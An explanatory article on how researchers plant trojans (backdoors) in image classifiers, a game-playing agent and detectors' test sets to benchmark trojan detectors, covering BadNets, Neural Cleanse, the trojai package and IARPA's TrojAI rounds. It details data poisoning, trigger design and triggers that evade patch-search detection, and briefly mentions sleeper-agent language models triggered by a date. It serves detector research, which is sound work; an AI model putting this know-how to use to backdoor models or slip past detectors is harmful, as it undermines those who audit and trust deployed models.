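# Planting trojans in neural networks to test trojan detectors: how the benchmarks are built and what they can show

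## What a trojan is and why detectors are tested on planted ones

A trojan, or backdoor, in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network does what its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to computer security, where it refers to programs that steal data in the background while the infected computer keeps working well.

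Researchers have written many programs that inspect a trained network and estimate whether it contains a trojan. To test such a detector, they plant trojans in some networks, train others without any, and check how well the detector separates the two groups.

### The stop sign and the yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Gu and colleagues took a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together, without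 changing its architecture.

The yellow square is the trigger. The trojan is the behaviour that the square switches on, which is labelling a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Stop signs are the source class, whose triggered examples the network mislabels, and speed-limit signs are the target class, which the network assigns to those examples.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the false label. A reported rate should specify whether it is a share of the original training set or the enlarged one, because adding one altered copy for every ten originals gives a tenth of the first and an eleventh of the second. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the attack still worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set. Higher rates made the trojan more reliable but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary digits.

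Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, averaged 89.3% over the three kinds of sign, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A buyer could notice this by comparing the network with a version trained without the altered images, but buyers rarely have one. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, was 90.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

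A trojan succeeds if the model behaves normally without the trigger and shows the planted behaviour with it. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), which introduces the trojai package for producing such models in bulk, uses the same two criteria and leaves the required success rate to the attacker. In Gu and colleagues' formal version, the trojaned model must reach *a**, the lowest accuracy the buyer will accept, on the buyer's own test data, which the attacker has never seen. For every input that contains the trigger, its output must also differ from that of an honestly trained model.

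The comparison with a clean network matters because a sticker makes signs harder for any network to classify. With the yellow square on the signs, the clean network's average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. Gu and colleagues had trained a trojaned network to put signs with the trigger in a random wrong class, and its accuracy on those signs dropped to 1.3%.

The first condition also limits the choice of trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for research proposals, says that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will go off during testing and alert the users. The attacker also wants to control when the trigger appears, or at least know when it will appear. The trigger need not be a sticker. IARPA's *TrojAI* program page describes a hypothetical classifier that tells soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a military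 patch a civilian. In the language models that researchers call sleeper agents, the trigger can be a date in the prompt.

### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

An attacker who corrupts training data so that the model just gets worse has poisoned the data without planting a trojan. The U.S. Army Research Office distinguishes the two by specificity. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a jointly trained network, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the network to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Testing on any decent validation set would reveal the problem, and nobody would deploy the model. But poisoning the training data is also the most common way to plant a trojan. An attacker can also plant one by editing the network's weights, the numbers it learns during training.

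An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to make a trained network misclassify it, without tampering with the network itself. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a trojan is put there by an attacker. In *Neural Cleanse*, which introduced one of the first trojan detectors, Wang, Yao and colleagues add that an adversarial alteration works on one image and fails on others, while a trigger works on any image that carries it.

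That second distinction is not sharp, because some adversarial alterations work across many images, and attackers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concede that the two behave very similarly, so a detector that finds a patch flipping the network's output may have found either. The difference lies in the model's history, which a detector has no access to. The people who built the test models therefore trained them to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. They also aimed for high accuracy, because a badly trained network that keeps getting one class wrong can look like a trojaned one. False positives were still a major problem, and natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, blur the boundary further.

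### What the buyer can see

The usual threat model (an account of what the attacker can do and what the defender can see) has a buyer and a supplier. In Gu and colleagues' version, the buyer sends a training set and a description of the network to an outside trainer, who sends back the weights. The buyer tests the model on held-out data and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The trainer may change the training procedure in any way, as long as the weights fit the architecture the buyer asked for.

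Alternatively, the buyer downloads a finished model from a public repository and adapts it with further training, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of a trojaned American sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A clean network retrained the same way fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trojan was weaker after the retraining but still worked.

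The U.S. Army Research Office finds it impractical to defend against trojans by protecting the training data when a data set has a billion items gathered from the public. The user also often doesn't train the model. Kiran Karra, a research engineer quoted in Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, names bought models and borrowed data as the two main opportunities for an attacker.

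The call for proposals assumes that the user already has the complete model. The detector receives the architecture, the weights and the source code, and it can run the model, perhaps with a few valid inputs to start from. It does not get the training data, the training logs, any input known to contain the trigger, or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It must automatically produce a probability that the model has a trojan. Trying every possible trigger is also ruled out, and the organisers planned to make the space of triggers too large to search that way.

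These restrictions are severe and exclude useful methods, such as searching the training set for odd clusters of examples. An organisation that trains its own models has that data and ought to use it. But the restrictions fit a buyer who has a finished model and cannot see how it was made, which Reese and colleagues describe as the position of many organisations.

### Why the trojans have to be planted

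Researchers plant trojans to test detectors because nobody has collected malicious models from the wild the way antivirus firms collect viruses. Reese and colleagues report that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that trojan detectors applied to models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack.

That last result also shows why downloaded models make a poor test of a detector. Suppose a detector flags none of a thousand downloaded models. The models may all be clean, or the detector may be missing trojans. If it flags ten, nobody can tell how many are false alarms, because there is no independent way to establish that a downloaded network is clean.

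Whoever builds a test set by planting trojans knows which models have one and what its trigger, source class and target class are, and so can count both misses and false alarms. The builder can also vary one thing at a time, such as the size of the trigger, and see when detection fails. Labelled models also help in developing detectors. The first stage of the 2019 call was to provide about 1,000 of them, with a further 100 held back for testing. However, a score on planted trojans directly measures performance only on the kinds of trojan that the builder thought to plant.

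### The TrojAI program

That call launched the largest effort of this kind. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented its TrojAI program to prospective contractors in February 2019 and issued the call with the Army Research Office in May. Work began in 2020 and was planned to last two years, but in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover more kinds of model and to include mitigation, which means removing a trojan from a model that the owner wants to keep. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026.

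IARPA split the work between teams that built detectors and teams that built the test models and ran the evaluation. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the detector teams. The evaluation teams came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory. They organised the testing in rounds, each with its own task, set of models and public leaderboard. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

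### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most of the detectors that came out of the program belong to one of two families. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any input through it. There is some reason to expect such anomalies, because Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their trojaned sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. Something in the weights had to be producing that response. But they found the neurons by feeding in triggered images, which a defender does not have. A defender usually needs a reference set of similar models instead, to learn what clean and trojaned weights look like. According to Reese and colleagues, these methods are fast and work best on small models but lose much of their power on large ones, where the trace of a trojan becomes statistically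 insignificant.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for a change to the input that would act as a trigger. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the program's rounds, especially as the models grew.

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, is the classic version of the method. It relies on the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut to one class. Making a clean network label every image a speed-limit sign would require changing a large part of each image. If the network has a trojan that sends every image with a small sticker to that class, adding the sticker is enough, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than this trigger.

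The detector takes each class *t* in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends all inputs there. A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program then adjusts *m* and Δ, over a set of clean images, to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

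Here f(x′) is the network's output for the patched image. The loss is high when that output is a class other than *t*. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets the balance between making the patch work and keeping it small, and the program tunes it so that more than 99% of the images are classified as *t*.

This gives one patch size per class. Neural Cleanse then searches for a class whose patch is abnormally small, using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. For example, if five classes had patch sizes of 16, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels, the median would be 100 and the distances from it would be 84, 10, 0, 5 and 10. The median of those distances is 10, and multiplying it by a standard constant of 1.4826 gives about 14.8. The first class is 84 pixels below the median, so its anomaly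 index is 84 / 14.8, or about 5.7. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

In the method's original tests, all six trojaned models had an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same models all stayed below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the target class. In one face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target along with 23 classes that were not targets. A full scan of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut for models with many classes. The search also does not always recover the attacker's own trigger. In another face recogniser, the planted square covered 576 pixels, while the recovered patch's mask values summed to only 171, yet the patch caused the misclassification just as well.

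The method assumes that most classes are untouched and that the trigger is small and works on images of every class. The stop-sign trojan breaks the last assumption, because Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs, and a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs may have no effect on a warning sign. Wang and colleagues anticipated triggers that work only on certain classes and offered a modified version of the method for them. The U.S. Army Research Office raised a different objection, that such searches look for a trigger at fixed pixels. A square in the middle of a real stop sign appears at different pixels in every photograph, and its angle and lighting vary too.

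Early work by Karra and colleagues suggested that a detector's score depends heavily on the models chosen to test it. They planted trojans in a large set of handwritten-digit classifiers, varying the trigger, the poisoning rate and the training settings. Neural Cleanse, which had succeeded on this task in its developers' own trial, found an anomaly in about 18% of these classifiers.

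## Generating poisoned data and training a trojaned model

Karra and colleagues made those digit classifiers with trojai, a free Python package they wrote at Johns Hopkins APL with IARPA's support. Before that, researchers planted trojans with their own scripts and training procedures, so results were hard to repeat and it was unclear whether a finding about one trigger would hold for another. The package takes a description of a trigger, a data set and a network, and produces as many trojaned models as a study needs.

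The software has a datagen part, which makes examples with and without the trigger, and a modelgen part, which trains networks on them. An experiment definition connects the two by listing the examples a network will receive and their labels. In the paper's main example, the goal is a network that classifies handwritten digits correctly but labels a 4 as a 5 whenever the image contains a small mark.

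### Making the triggered images

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of the numerals 0 to 9. The user builds the triggered images from four kinds of object, which TrojAI's *Getting Started* guide explains using MNIST.

An Entity is a whole example, such as the image of a 4, or a piece of one, such as the mark. In text, an Entity may be a sentence or a paragraph. An image Entity can also have a mask, which shows where in the image the program may paste something else. A text Entity stores its words in a linked list, which makes it easy to insert a trigger sentence in the middle.

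A Transform takes one Entity and returns an altered version. It may rotate, resize, blur or recolour the mark. A Merge takes two Entities and returns one, for example by pasting the mark onto the 4 at a fixed or random position. A Pipeline is a sequence of Transforms and Merges. The package's standard Pipeline, XFormMerge, transforms the digit and the mark, merges them, and can then transform the result, for instance by smoothing the edges of the pasted mark.

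For MNIST, the program first converts the digits into ordinary image files, colouring them if the user wants, and saves them in a folder of clean data with lists of their labels. It then runs the Pipeline on those files and saves each triggered version in another folder under the same file name, so it can look up the true label of a triggered image in the lists for the clean ones. The user can add a folder for each further trigger, all made from the same digits. If the Pipeline only pastes a mark, two files with the same name differ only in that mark, so the mark must cause any difference in a network's outputs for them.

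The package comes with three marks: a reversed Greek lambda, like the pattern Gu and colleagues put on their digits; a solid rectangle; and a rectangle of randomly lit pixels that looks like a QR code. It also includes a few colour filters that can serve as triggers, and users can write their own Entities, Transforms and Merges. Karra and colleagues add that researchers can use the same marks as decoys instead of triggers.

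### Listing what the network will see

At this point the user has clean digits and triggered copies, but has not yet poisoned a training set. The experiment definition does that. It consists of three CSV files, which are plain tables with values separated by commas. One lists the training examples, another the test examples without the trigger, and another the test examples with it. All three have the same four columns. For the digit example, some rows of the training file would look like this:

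| File | True label | Train label | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plain 7 | 7 | 7 | False |
| a plain 4 | 4 | 4 | False |
| a 4 with the reverse lambda | 4 | 5 | True |

The true label is the digit the image shows, and the train label is the one the network learns to output. The ClassicExperiment class writes the three files. The user specifies where the images are, how to split them, and how to relabel the triggered ones.

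Keeping these lists separate from the images lets a researcher raise the poisoning rate from 5% to 50% by writing a new training list. Because the images stay the same, two experiments can differ only in the poisoning rate.

The user also has to check the lists for mistakes. According to TrojAI's class reference, the program checks that the files exist but does not check their contents. If the user forgets to change the labels of the triggered 4s, training will run without an error and produce a network with no trojan.

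### Training the networks

The modelgen part has five main components, including the DataManager, which reads the three CSV files and loads the examples. The ArchitectureFactory supplies a new, untrained network each time the program calls it, so a researcher can train 15 models with the same settings, each from scratch. The OptimizerInterface defines how to train and test a network, and the package includes one ready-made version for images and one for text.

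To produce a model, the Runner loads the data through the DataManager, gets an untrained network from the ArchitectureFactory, trains and tests the network, and saves it with a summary of its results. The ModelGenerator starts many Runners, on one machine or across a computing cluster.

The program trains the network in the usual way, feeding it small batches of examples and adjusting the weights after each batch. By default it holds back 5% of the training examples as a validation set and measures the network's error on them after each epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. The user can turn on early stopping, which ends training when that error hasn't improved for several epochs. The user can also train the network on clean digits before the poisoned ones, or turn on adversarial training, which makes the network harder to fool with adversarial examples.

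The training program processes a marked 4 labeled 5 like any other image with the label 5, so the network learns the trojan in the same way that it learns to classify the digits.

### What others can repeat

Karra and colleagues write the full record of a study as (D, E, M), where D is the data set, E is the experiment definition and M is the set of trained models. D and E record every image used in training and every false label. With these and the training settings, another team can train more models of the same kind, or change one setting to see its effect. A team that also has M can run its own detector on the same networks, so any difference between two detectors' scores cannot be due to different test models.

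A team that retrains from only D, E and the settings will get different weights, though, unless it fixes the random seed itself (the starting number that makes random choices repeatable). TrojAI's source code chooses the validation examples at random and shuffles the rest, and a developer note lists fixing the seed as unfinished work. Retrained models are good enough for studying averages over many models, but checking a claim about a particular network requires its saved file.

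The experiment definition also records only what the builder meant to plant. The network may not have learned the trojan, or a bug may have removed the trigger. Half of the models in the test set for the first TrojAI round were supposed to have a trojan, but according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* listing, a software bug left two of the models marked as poisoned without a trigger. A detector that correctly classified them as clean would have lost points. The builder therefore has to measure what each model does before trusting its label.

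### Three accuracies

The package reports three accuracies for each finished model. Clean accuracy covers all the test images without the trigger. Triggered accuracy covers the test images with the trigger, and it is the attack success rate because the program counts the false label as correct. The third accuracy covers only clean images from the source classes, which are the 4s in the digit example.

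The accuracy on plain 4s shows whether a network has stopped recognising 4s. Suppose a network labels every 4 as a 5, with or without the mark. Its triggered accuracy is 100%, although the mark has no effect. If it classifies the other nine digits perfectly, its clean accuracy is 90%, because the program averages the accuracies for the ten digits. A network that misclassifies only half of the plain 4s can reach a clean accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy on plain 4s would be 50%.

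Users should check this figure before relying on it. Comments in TrojAI's source code are inconsistent about the images used to calculate it, describing them both as images without the trigger and as triggered images with their correct labels. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / trojai/trojai issues and pull requests* also lists a proposed fix for a bug in the code that selects these images, still open after about four years.

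The package does not automatically measure how the trigger affects a clean network, a comparison that Gu and colleagues made for their traffic signs. A researcher who wants this comparison also has to train clean networks and test them on the triggered images.

### The 2,160 digit classifiers

Karra and colleagues used the package to find out which settings make a trojan easy to plant. In every experiment they put a mark on some of the 4s and relabelled those images as 5s. They varied five things:

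- the poisoning rate, at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%
- the mark, either the reverse lambda or the random rectangle
- its position, either fixed or different in each image
- its angle, either upright or rotated
- the batch size, at 16, 32 or 64 images

This gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 configurations. They trained 15 networks for each, all with the same architecture, for a total of 2,160.

They do not specify what the poisoning rate is a percentage of. They altered only 4s, which make up about a tenth of MNIST, so the highest rate, 50%, is most likely a percentage of the 4s. If so, it affects about 5% of the whole training set.

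They then counted the models that reached an accuracy threshold of 95%, and called this number the model yield. With the reverse lambda in a fixed position, nearly all of the models passed. With an upright reverse lambda in a random position and a batch size of 16, 13 of the 15 models passed at 5% poisoning but only 2 of the 15 at 50%. The other batch sizes show the same decline. Adding the three batch sizes together gives the number of models that passed out of 45 for each kind of upright mark:

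| Mark and position | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse lambda, fixed | 45 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 | 43 |
| Reverse lambda, random | 41 | 36 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Random rectangle, random | 45 | 44 | 41 | 32 | 28 | 29 |

If the same proportion passed, someone building a test set of 100 models with a moving reverse lambda at 50% poisoning would have to train about 750 networks. The models that passed would also be an unusual group, and a detector's score on them might not hold for the discarded ones.

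### What the threshold measured

It is strange that more poisoning should make a trojan harder to plant, since a higher rate gives the network more examples of the trigger, and Gu and colleagues found that it made their digit trojans more reliable. Part of the explanation may be the threshold for passing a model, which Karra and colleagues describe in two ways. In a note to their results, a model must reach 95% on "clean and triggered data performance", while in the main text it must have at least 95% accuracy on "the clean data with and without triggers".

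Under the note's fairly clear wording, a model must classify ordinary digits correctly and label at least 95% of the marked 4s as 5s. The main text could mean the same thing, but it could also mean that a model had to do well on clean images in general and on clean images of 4s. In that case, a model could pass even if its trojan hardly worked.

The yields fit the second reading better. Suppose a network has trouble detecting a small mark that keeps moving. At 5% poisoning, it can still read ordinary digits well despite the few 4s labelled as 5s, so it passes. At 50%, half of the 4s in its training data are labelled as 5s. If it cannot detect the mark, it can only guess how to label a 4, so it fails. A mark in a fixed position is easy to detect, so those models pass at every rate. The reading in the note would mean that the networks learned the moving mark from a few examples but failed to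 learn it from many.

Still, the evidence is indirect. Karra and colleagues treat the models that passed as properly trojaned, which supports the reading in the note, but they do not report which accuracy requirement the failed models missed. They recorded how often the accepted models classified a marked 4 as a 5 but published only averages, so readers cannot tell how many of those models had a working trojan.

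### The batch-size explanation

Networks trained with smaller batches needed fewer epochs, averaging 14.1 with batches of 16, 15.7 with batches of 32, and 17.9 with batches of 64. Accuracy on triggered images was about the same for all three batch sizes. Karra and colleagues suggest that small batches help the network learn the clean and triggered images together "because a larger percentage of the batch is triggered".

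This is wrong as a general statement. If 5% of the training images carry the trigger, a batch of 16 contains 0.8 of them on average and a batch of 64 contains 3.2, which is 5% of the batch in both cases. Batch size does change how unevenly the triggered images are spread across batches. The chance that a batch contains none is about 44% (0.95^16) for batches of 16 and about 4% (0.95^64) for batches of 64. Among batches that contain at least one, triggered images make up on average about 9% of a batch of 16 and 5% of a batch of 64. Karra and colleagues may have had this in mind, but they offer no evidence that it affects the speed of training.

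A simpler explanation for why the network with batches of 16 needed fewer passes through the data is that the program adjusts the weights once per batch. That network got four times as many adjustments per epoch as the one with batches of 64, and about three times as many in total, even with its shorter training.

### What the 18% detection rate means

Karra and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the models that passed. On average, it found an anomaly in 19.61% of models when the mark had a fixed position and in 14.13% when the mark moved. It also did better with the reverse lambda, at 20.59%, than with the random rectangle, at 13.16%. In the text, they report the 14.13% figure for moving reverse lambdas only, but the averages are consistent with each other only if it covers both marks. Either pair averages about 16.9%, slightly below the 18% in the paper's abstract, and they do not explain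 the difference.

The experiment included no clean models. The lowest poisoning rate was 5%, so all 2,160 networks trained on some altered images. The 18% is therefore the share of trojaned models that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the experiment did not measure how often it flags clean ones. An alarm would be no evidence of a trojan if Neural Cleanse also flagged 18% of clean digit classifiers, but strong evidence if it flagged only 1% of them. In either case, the method would still miss most trojans. Wang and colleagues reported no false alarms in their own tests, but they tested only a handful of clean models.

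Some of the trojaned models that Neural Cleanse missed may not have had a working trigger. At 5% poisoning, it flagged 15 of the 90 accepted models with a fixed reverse lambda, but only 2 of the 84 with a moving one. At 30%, it flagged 11 of the 38 accepted models with a moving one. We would expect this pattern if many of the moving marks at 5% had never become working triggers. A weak trojan gives the detector little to find, so counting it as a miss makes the detector look worse than it is.

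Karra and colleagues added the trigger only to 4s, which may also have put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because its standard search looks for a trigger that works on every class. They do not report whether they used the modified search for class-specific triggers, or whether the class Neural Cleanse flagged was the 5.

Differences between individual configurations mean little, because each had at most 15 models. If the true detection rate were 18%, the detector would flag 2.7 of 15 models on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so flagging 1 model in one configuration and 4 in another could easily be chance. The gaps between the two marks and between fixed and moving positions are more credible because each is based on hundreds of models.

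*Backdoors in DRL* (2025) reviews several attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse, including one that combines a trojan with adversarial changes to the input. The marks in the MNIST experiment were much simpler than these attacks, and Karra and colleagues had not designed them to escape detection. A low score on these marks would be a more serious problem for Neural Cleanse, but the published results cannot establish that problem because they do not include clean models or an attack success rate for each trojaned model.

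### A boxer that lets itself be hit

Karra and colleagues also planted a trojan by reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for its actions. The researcher poisons the environment, because the agent produces its own data by acting there and has no fixed set of labelled examples to poison.

The agent played the Atari game Boxing, in which each boxer scores by punching the other. Instead of the screen image, it received seven numbers from the game's memory for each of four successive moments: the clock, the two scores, and the horizontal and vertical positions of both boxers.

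The trigger changes the values that the agent receives from memory:

new value = (old value + 100) mod 256

Each value in memory lies between 0 and 255, and taking the remainder after dividing by 256 keeps the result in that range. With 100 added, 30 becomes 130 and 200 becomes 44. In a poisoned game, the program also multiplies the reward by −1, so the agent gains reward by taking punches and loses it by landing them.

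The agent trained in ten copies of the game at once, eight clean and two poisoned. About every 100,000 frames, Karra and colleagues had it play 20 clean games and 20 triggered ones. They counted the trojan as successful once the average score was at least 50 in clean games and below −50 in triggered ones. The agent met this criterion after about 21.5 million frames. In a final test of 100 games of each kind, it averaged 52.22 in the clean games and −62.69 in the triggered ones.

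The result shows that a single agent can learn to win ordinary games and lose triggered ones. It is less informative about realistic attacks, because an attacker would need to alter the numbers that the agent reads from the game. The trigger also transforms the agent's whole view of the game, which probably makes it easier to recognise than a small mark in the corner of an image. Karra and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training environments, while *TrojDRL*, another tool for planting trojans in such agents, succeeded with as little as 0.025% of the training data poisoned. Karra and colleagues did not look for the lowest rate that would work, so the two figures do not show that either method is better.

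### What the package supports

The main package handles image and text classification. Its documentation still lists audio support as a future addition, and the class reference describes the text training code as a prototype. Karra and colleagues also hoped to add trojans designed to evade detectors, as well as object detection, in which a network finds and labels several things in one picture.

Reinforcement learning now has its own package, trojai_rl, which TrojAI's documentation describes as in "early prototype stages". Boxing is the only game in its list of modules, and its configuration code accepts only proximal policy optimisation, the training algorithm that Karra and colleagues used.

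Development of the main package appears to have stopped. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed the repository as created on 18 February 2020 and last changed on 12 June 2023. An automatic request to update one of the package's libraries from version 4.5.1 to 4.30.0 was still open. The TrojAI program itself continued, and Reese and colleagues list two of the package's three authors, Chace Ashcraft and Neil Fendley, on its testing and evaluation team in 2026.

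The code is still free to download and has a permissive licence, so researchers can use it to repeat the digit experiments or build similar sets of image and text classifiers. They will probably need to install older versions of the libraries it depends on. To plant trojans in language models that write text, they would need to add their own training code or use other software.

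## Kinds of trigger and kinds of effect

The digit classifiers in the MNIST study all had the same trojan, which made them read a 4 as a 5 when a certain mark was present. A detector can do well on one kind of trojan and miss the rest, so the TrojAI rounds varied what the trigger looked like, which inputs it worked on and what the network did in response.

For the early image rounds, Reese and colleagues made each picture by pasting an invented traffic sign onto a photograph of a street. To poison a picture, they added a coloured polygon to the sign or to the background. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, which describes the models in the second round, lists polygons with 3 to 12 sides and random colours, covering 2% to 25% of the image area. The networks sorted the signs into 5 to 25 classes.

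### Source and target classes

The simplest trojan in these rounds makes the network label images of one source class as one target class when the trigger is present, as the stop-sign trojan does. Reese and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping. A global trigger makes the network label images of every class as the same target class. The second round included both kinds and triggers that worked on two classes.

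The number of source classes affects how much work it takes to search for a trigger. With 25 classes, searching for a global trigger requires trying 25 possible targets, while searching for a one-to-one trigger requires trying each class as the source with every other class as the target, or 25 × 24 = 600 pairs.

A network can also have several triggers. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced the first round with more than one trigger in a model, and the program later used up to four. For example, one polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. Two triggers can also share a source class, so that a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue polygon turns it into class 4. The builders had to make such triggers different enough for the network to distinguish them. Four was a practical limit, because more triggers risked ordinary misclassifications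 that a detector could mistake for trojans.

It is unclear whether extra triggers make a trojaned model easier to catch. In the image round of September 2022, the number of triggers changed accuracy by at most 2% for the detectors that Reese and colleagues analysed. In an earlier image round, one of the two teams they analysed did about 8% worse on models with a single trigger.

### Conditions and decoys

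The builders could also make a trigger work only under certain conditions. With a condition on position, a polygon might work only at the bottom left of the sign. A red square could even make the model assign the sign to one class when placed on the left side and to another when placed on the right. With a condition on colour, a red polygon might work when a green one of the same shape does not. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, which describes a later round, adds conditions on texture and shape, so a red triangle could be harmless even when a red square is a trigger.

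A network won't learn these restrictions unless its training data include examples in which the trigger, or something like it, has no effect. Reese and colleagues therefore put triggers on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. They did the same with triggers in the wrong colour or position. NIST calls these decoys spurious triggers.

The stop-sign example that Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, use to explain the program can show what the decoys do. Suppose that the builders want a yellow square to turn stop signs, and only stop signs, into speed-limit signs:

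| Training image | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| stop sign | stop sign | ordinary example |
| warning sign | warning sign | ordinary example |
| stop sign with a yellow square | speed-limit sign | plants the trojan |
| warning sign with a yellow square | warning sign | decoy on another class |
| stop sign with a blue square | stop sign | decoy in another colour |

Without the decoys, the network could fit the other three rows by learning that anything with a square on it is a speed-limit sign. That would be a global trojan, and a square of any colour might set it off. The marked warning sign rules out this shortcut, because the network has to recognise the stop sign as well as the square. The blue square forces it to use the colour too.

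Decoys also make the clean models a fairer comparison. If yellow squares appeared only in the training data of trojaned models, a detector could succeed by checking whether a network had learned to recognise yellow squares. NIST therefore trained some clean models on images with spurious triggers. Such a network may well respond to a yellow square internally, but its classification stays the same.

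Decoys made little difference to the better detectors. Reese and colleagues found no effect on detection accuracy in the object-detection round of August 2022. In the February 2023 round, the share of spurious triggers affected one team's detectors, but those detectors scored well below the leading team's.

### Filters over the whole image

A trigger can also cover the whole picture. If the trigger were a sepia tone, for instance, the trojaned network would classify any stop sign photographed in sepia as a speed-limit sign. From the second round on, the builders used colour filters like those in photo apps, which Reese and colleagues call Instagram triggers. The second round had five, named Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster.

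These filters break the assumption behind Neural Cleanse and similar methods that the trigger is a compact patch. Neural Cleanse measures a patch's size by summing its mask values over all pixels. The networks in the second round took images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, so a polygon that covers 2% of the image has a mask sum of about 1,000. To imitate a filter that shifts every pixel 30% of the way towards brown, the mask would need a value of 0.3 everywhere, which adds up to about 15,000. That may be no smaller than the sum for a clean class, in which case the trojaned class would not stand out.

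Many filters do not fit Neural Cleanse's formula, which blends every image with the same fixed pattern. A filter can change each pixel according to its original colour, for example by darkening the shadows and warming the highlights.

Filters were easier to detect than polygons in the September 2022 round. Reese and colleagues analysed 96 detectors from six teams and found that accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned models without a filter trigger. Filters applied to only part of the image were also harder to detect. Reese and colleagues conclude that altering the whole image may be a worse way to evade detection than making a small local change.

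Both findings can be true. The filters defeat one kind of search, and by September 2022 the teams had had two years and several sets of labelled models to find other methods. One of the six teams, ICSI, worked on detectors that use weight statistics and do not search for a patch. The analysis also left out every detector that fell below a performance threshold, so it cannot show how badly filters hurt those detectors.

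### Boxes that vanish or move

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and labels every box, which gives an attacker more to interfere with than a classifier's single label. NIST lists four effects:

- misclassification, which changes the label of a box
- evasion, which deletes a box
- localization, which moves a box up, down, left or right by its own size
- injection, which adds a box around the trigger

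Each effect except injection can be local or global. A local trigger affects only the object it sits on. In one of Reese and colleagues' examples, a photograph shows several zebras, one of them with a patch on its side, and the network finds all of them except that one. A global trigger affects every object of the source class in the image, and it can sit in the background. (The word "global" therefore means something different here from its use for classifiers, where a global trigger works on every class.)

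The builders used both invented street scenes and real photographs. In an aerial photograph, they put the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. They also added texture to some polygons to make them harder to reconstruct.

Training a stable trojan into an object detector is harder than training one into a classifier. According to *DETOUR* (2026), which presents an attack on object detectors, this is because the network has to learn what the objects are and where they are at the same time. When the trigger moves to another part of the image, different features inside the network encode it, so the network gets less consistent evidence of what the trigger means. NIST used DETR as one of three architectures in its February 2023 round, but left out DETR models trained on aerial photographs because their training was too unstable. NIST does not attribute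 the instability to the trojans.

The kind of effect made a large difference to detection in the August 2022 round. The detectors that Reese and colleagues analysed gave the right answer for 67% of the models with a misclassification trigger and 89% of all other models. The second group includes clean models. Excluding them, using the counts and accuracies published for other factors, leaves about 93% for trojaned models with a different effect. Reese and colleagues do not explain the gap. The reason may be that object detectors often confuse similar classes anyway, so a changed label looks more like an ordinary mistake than a missing box does.

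### Words and phrases

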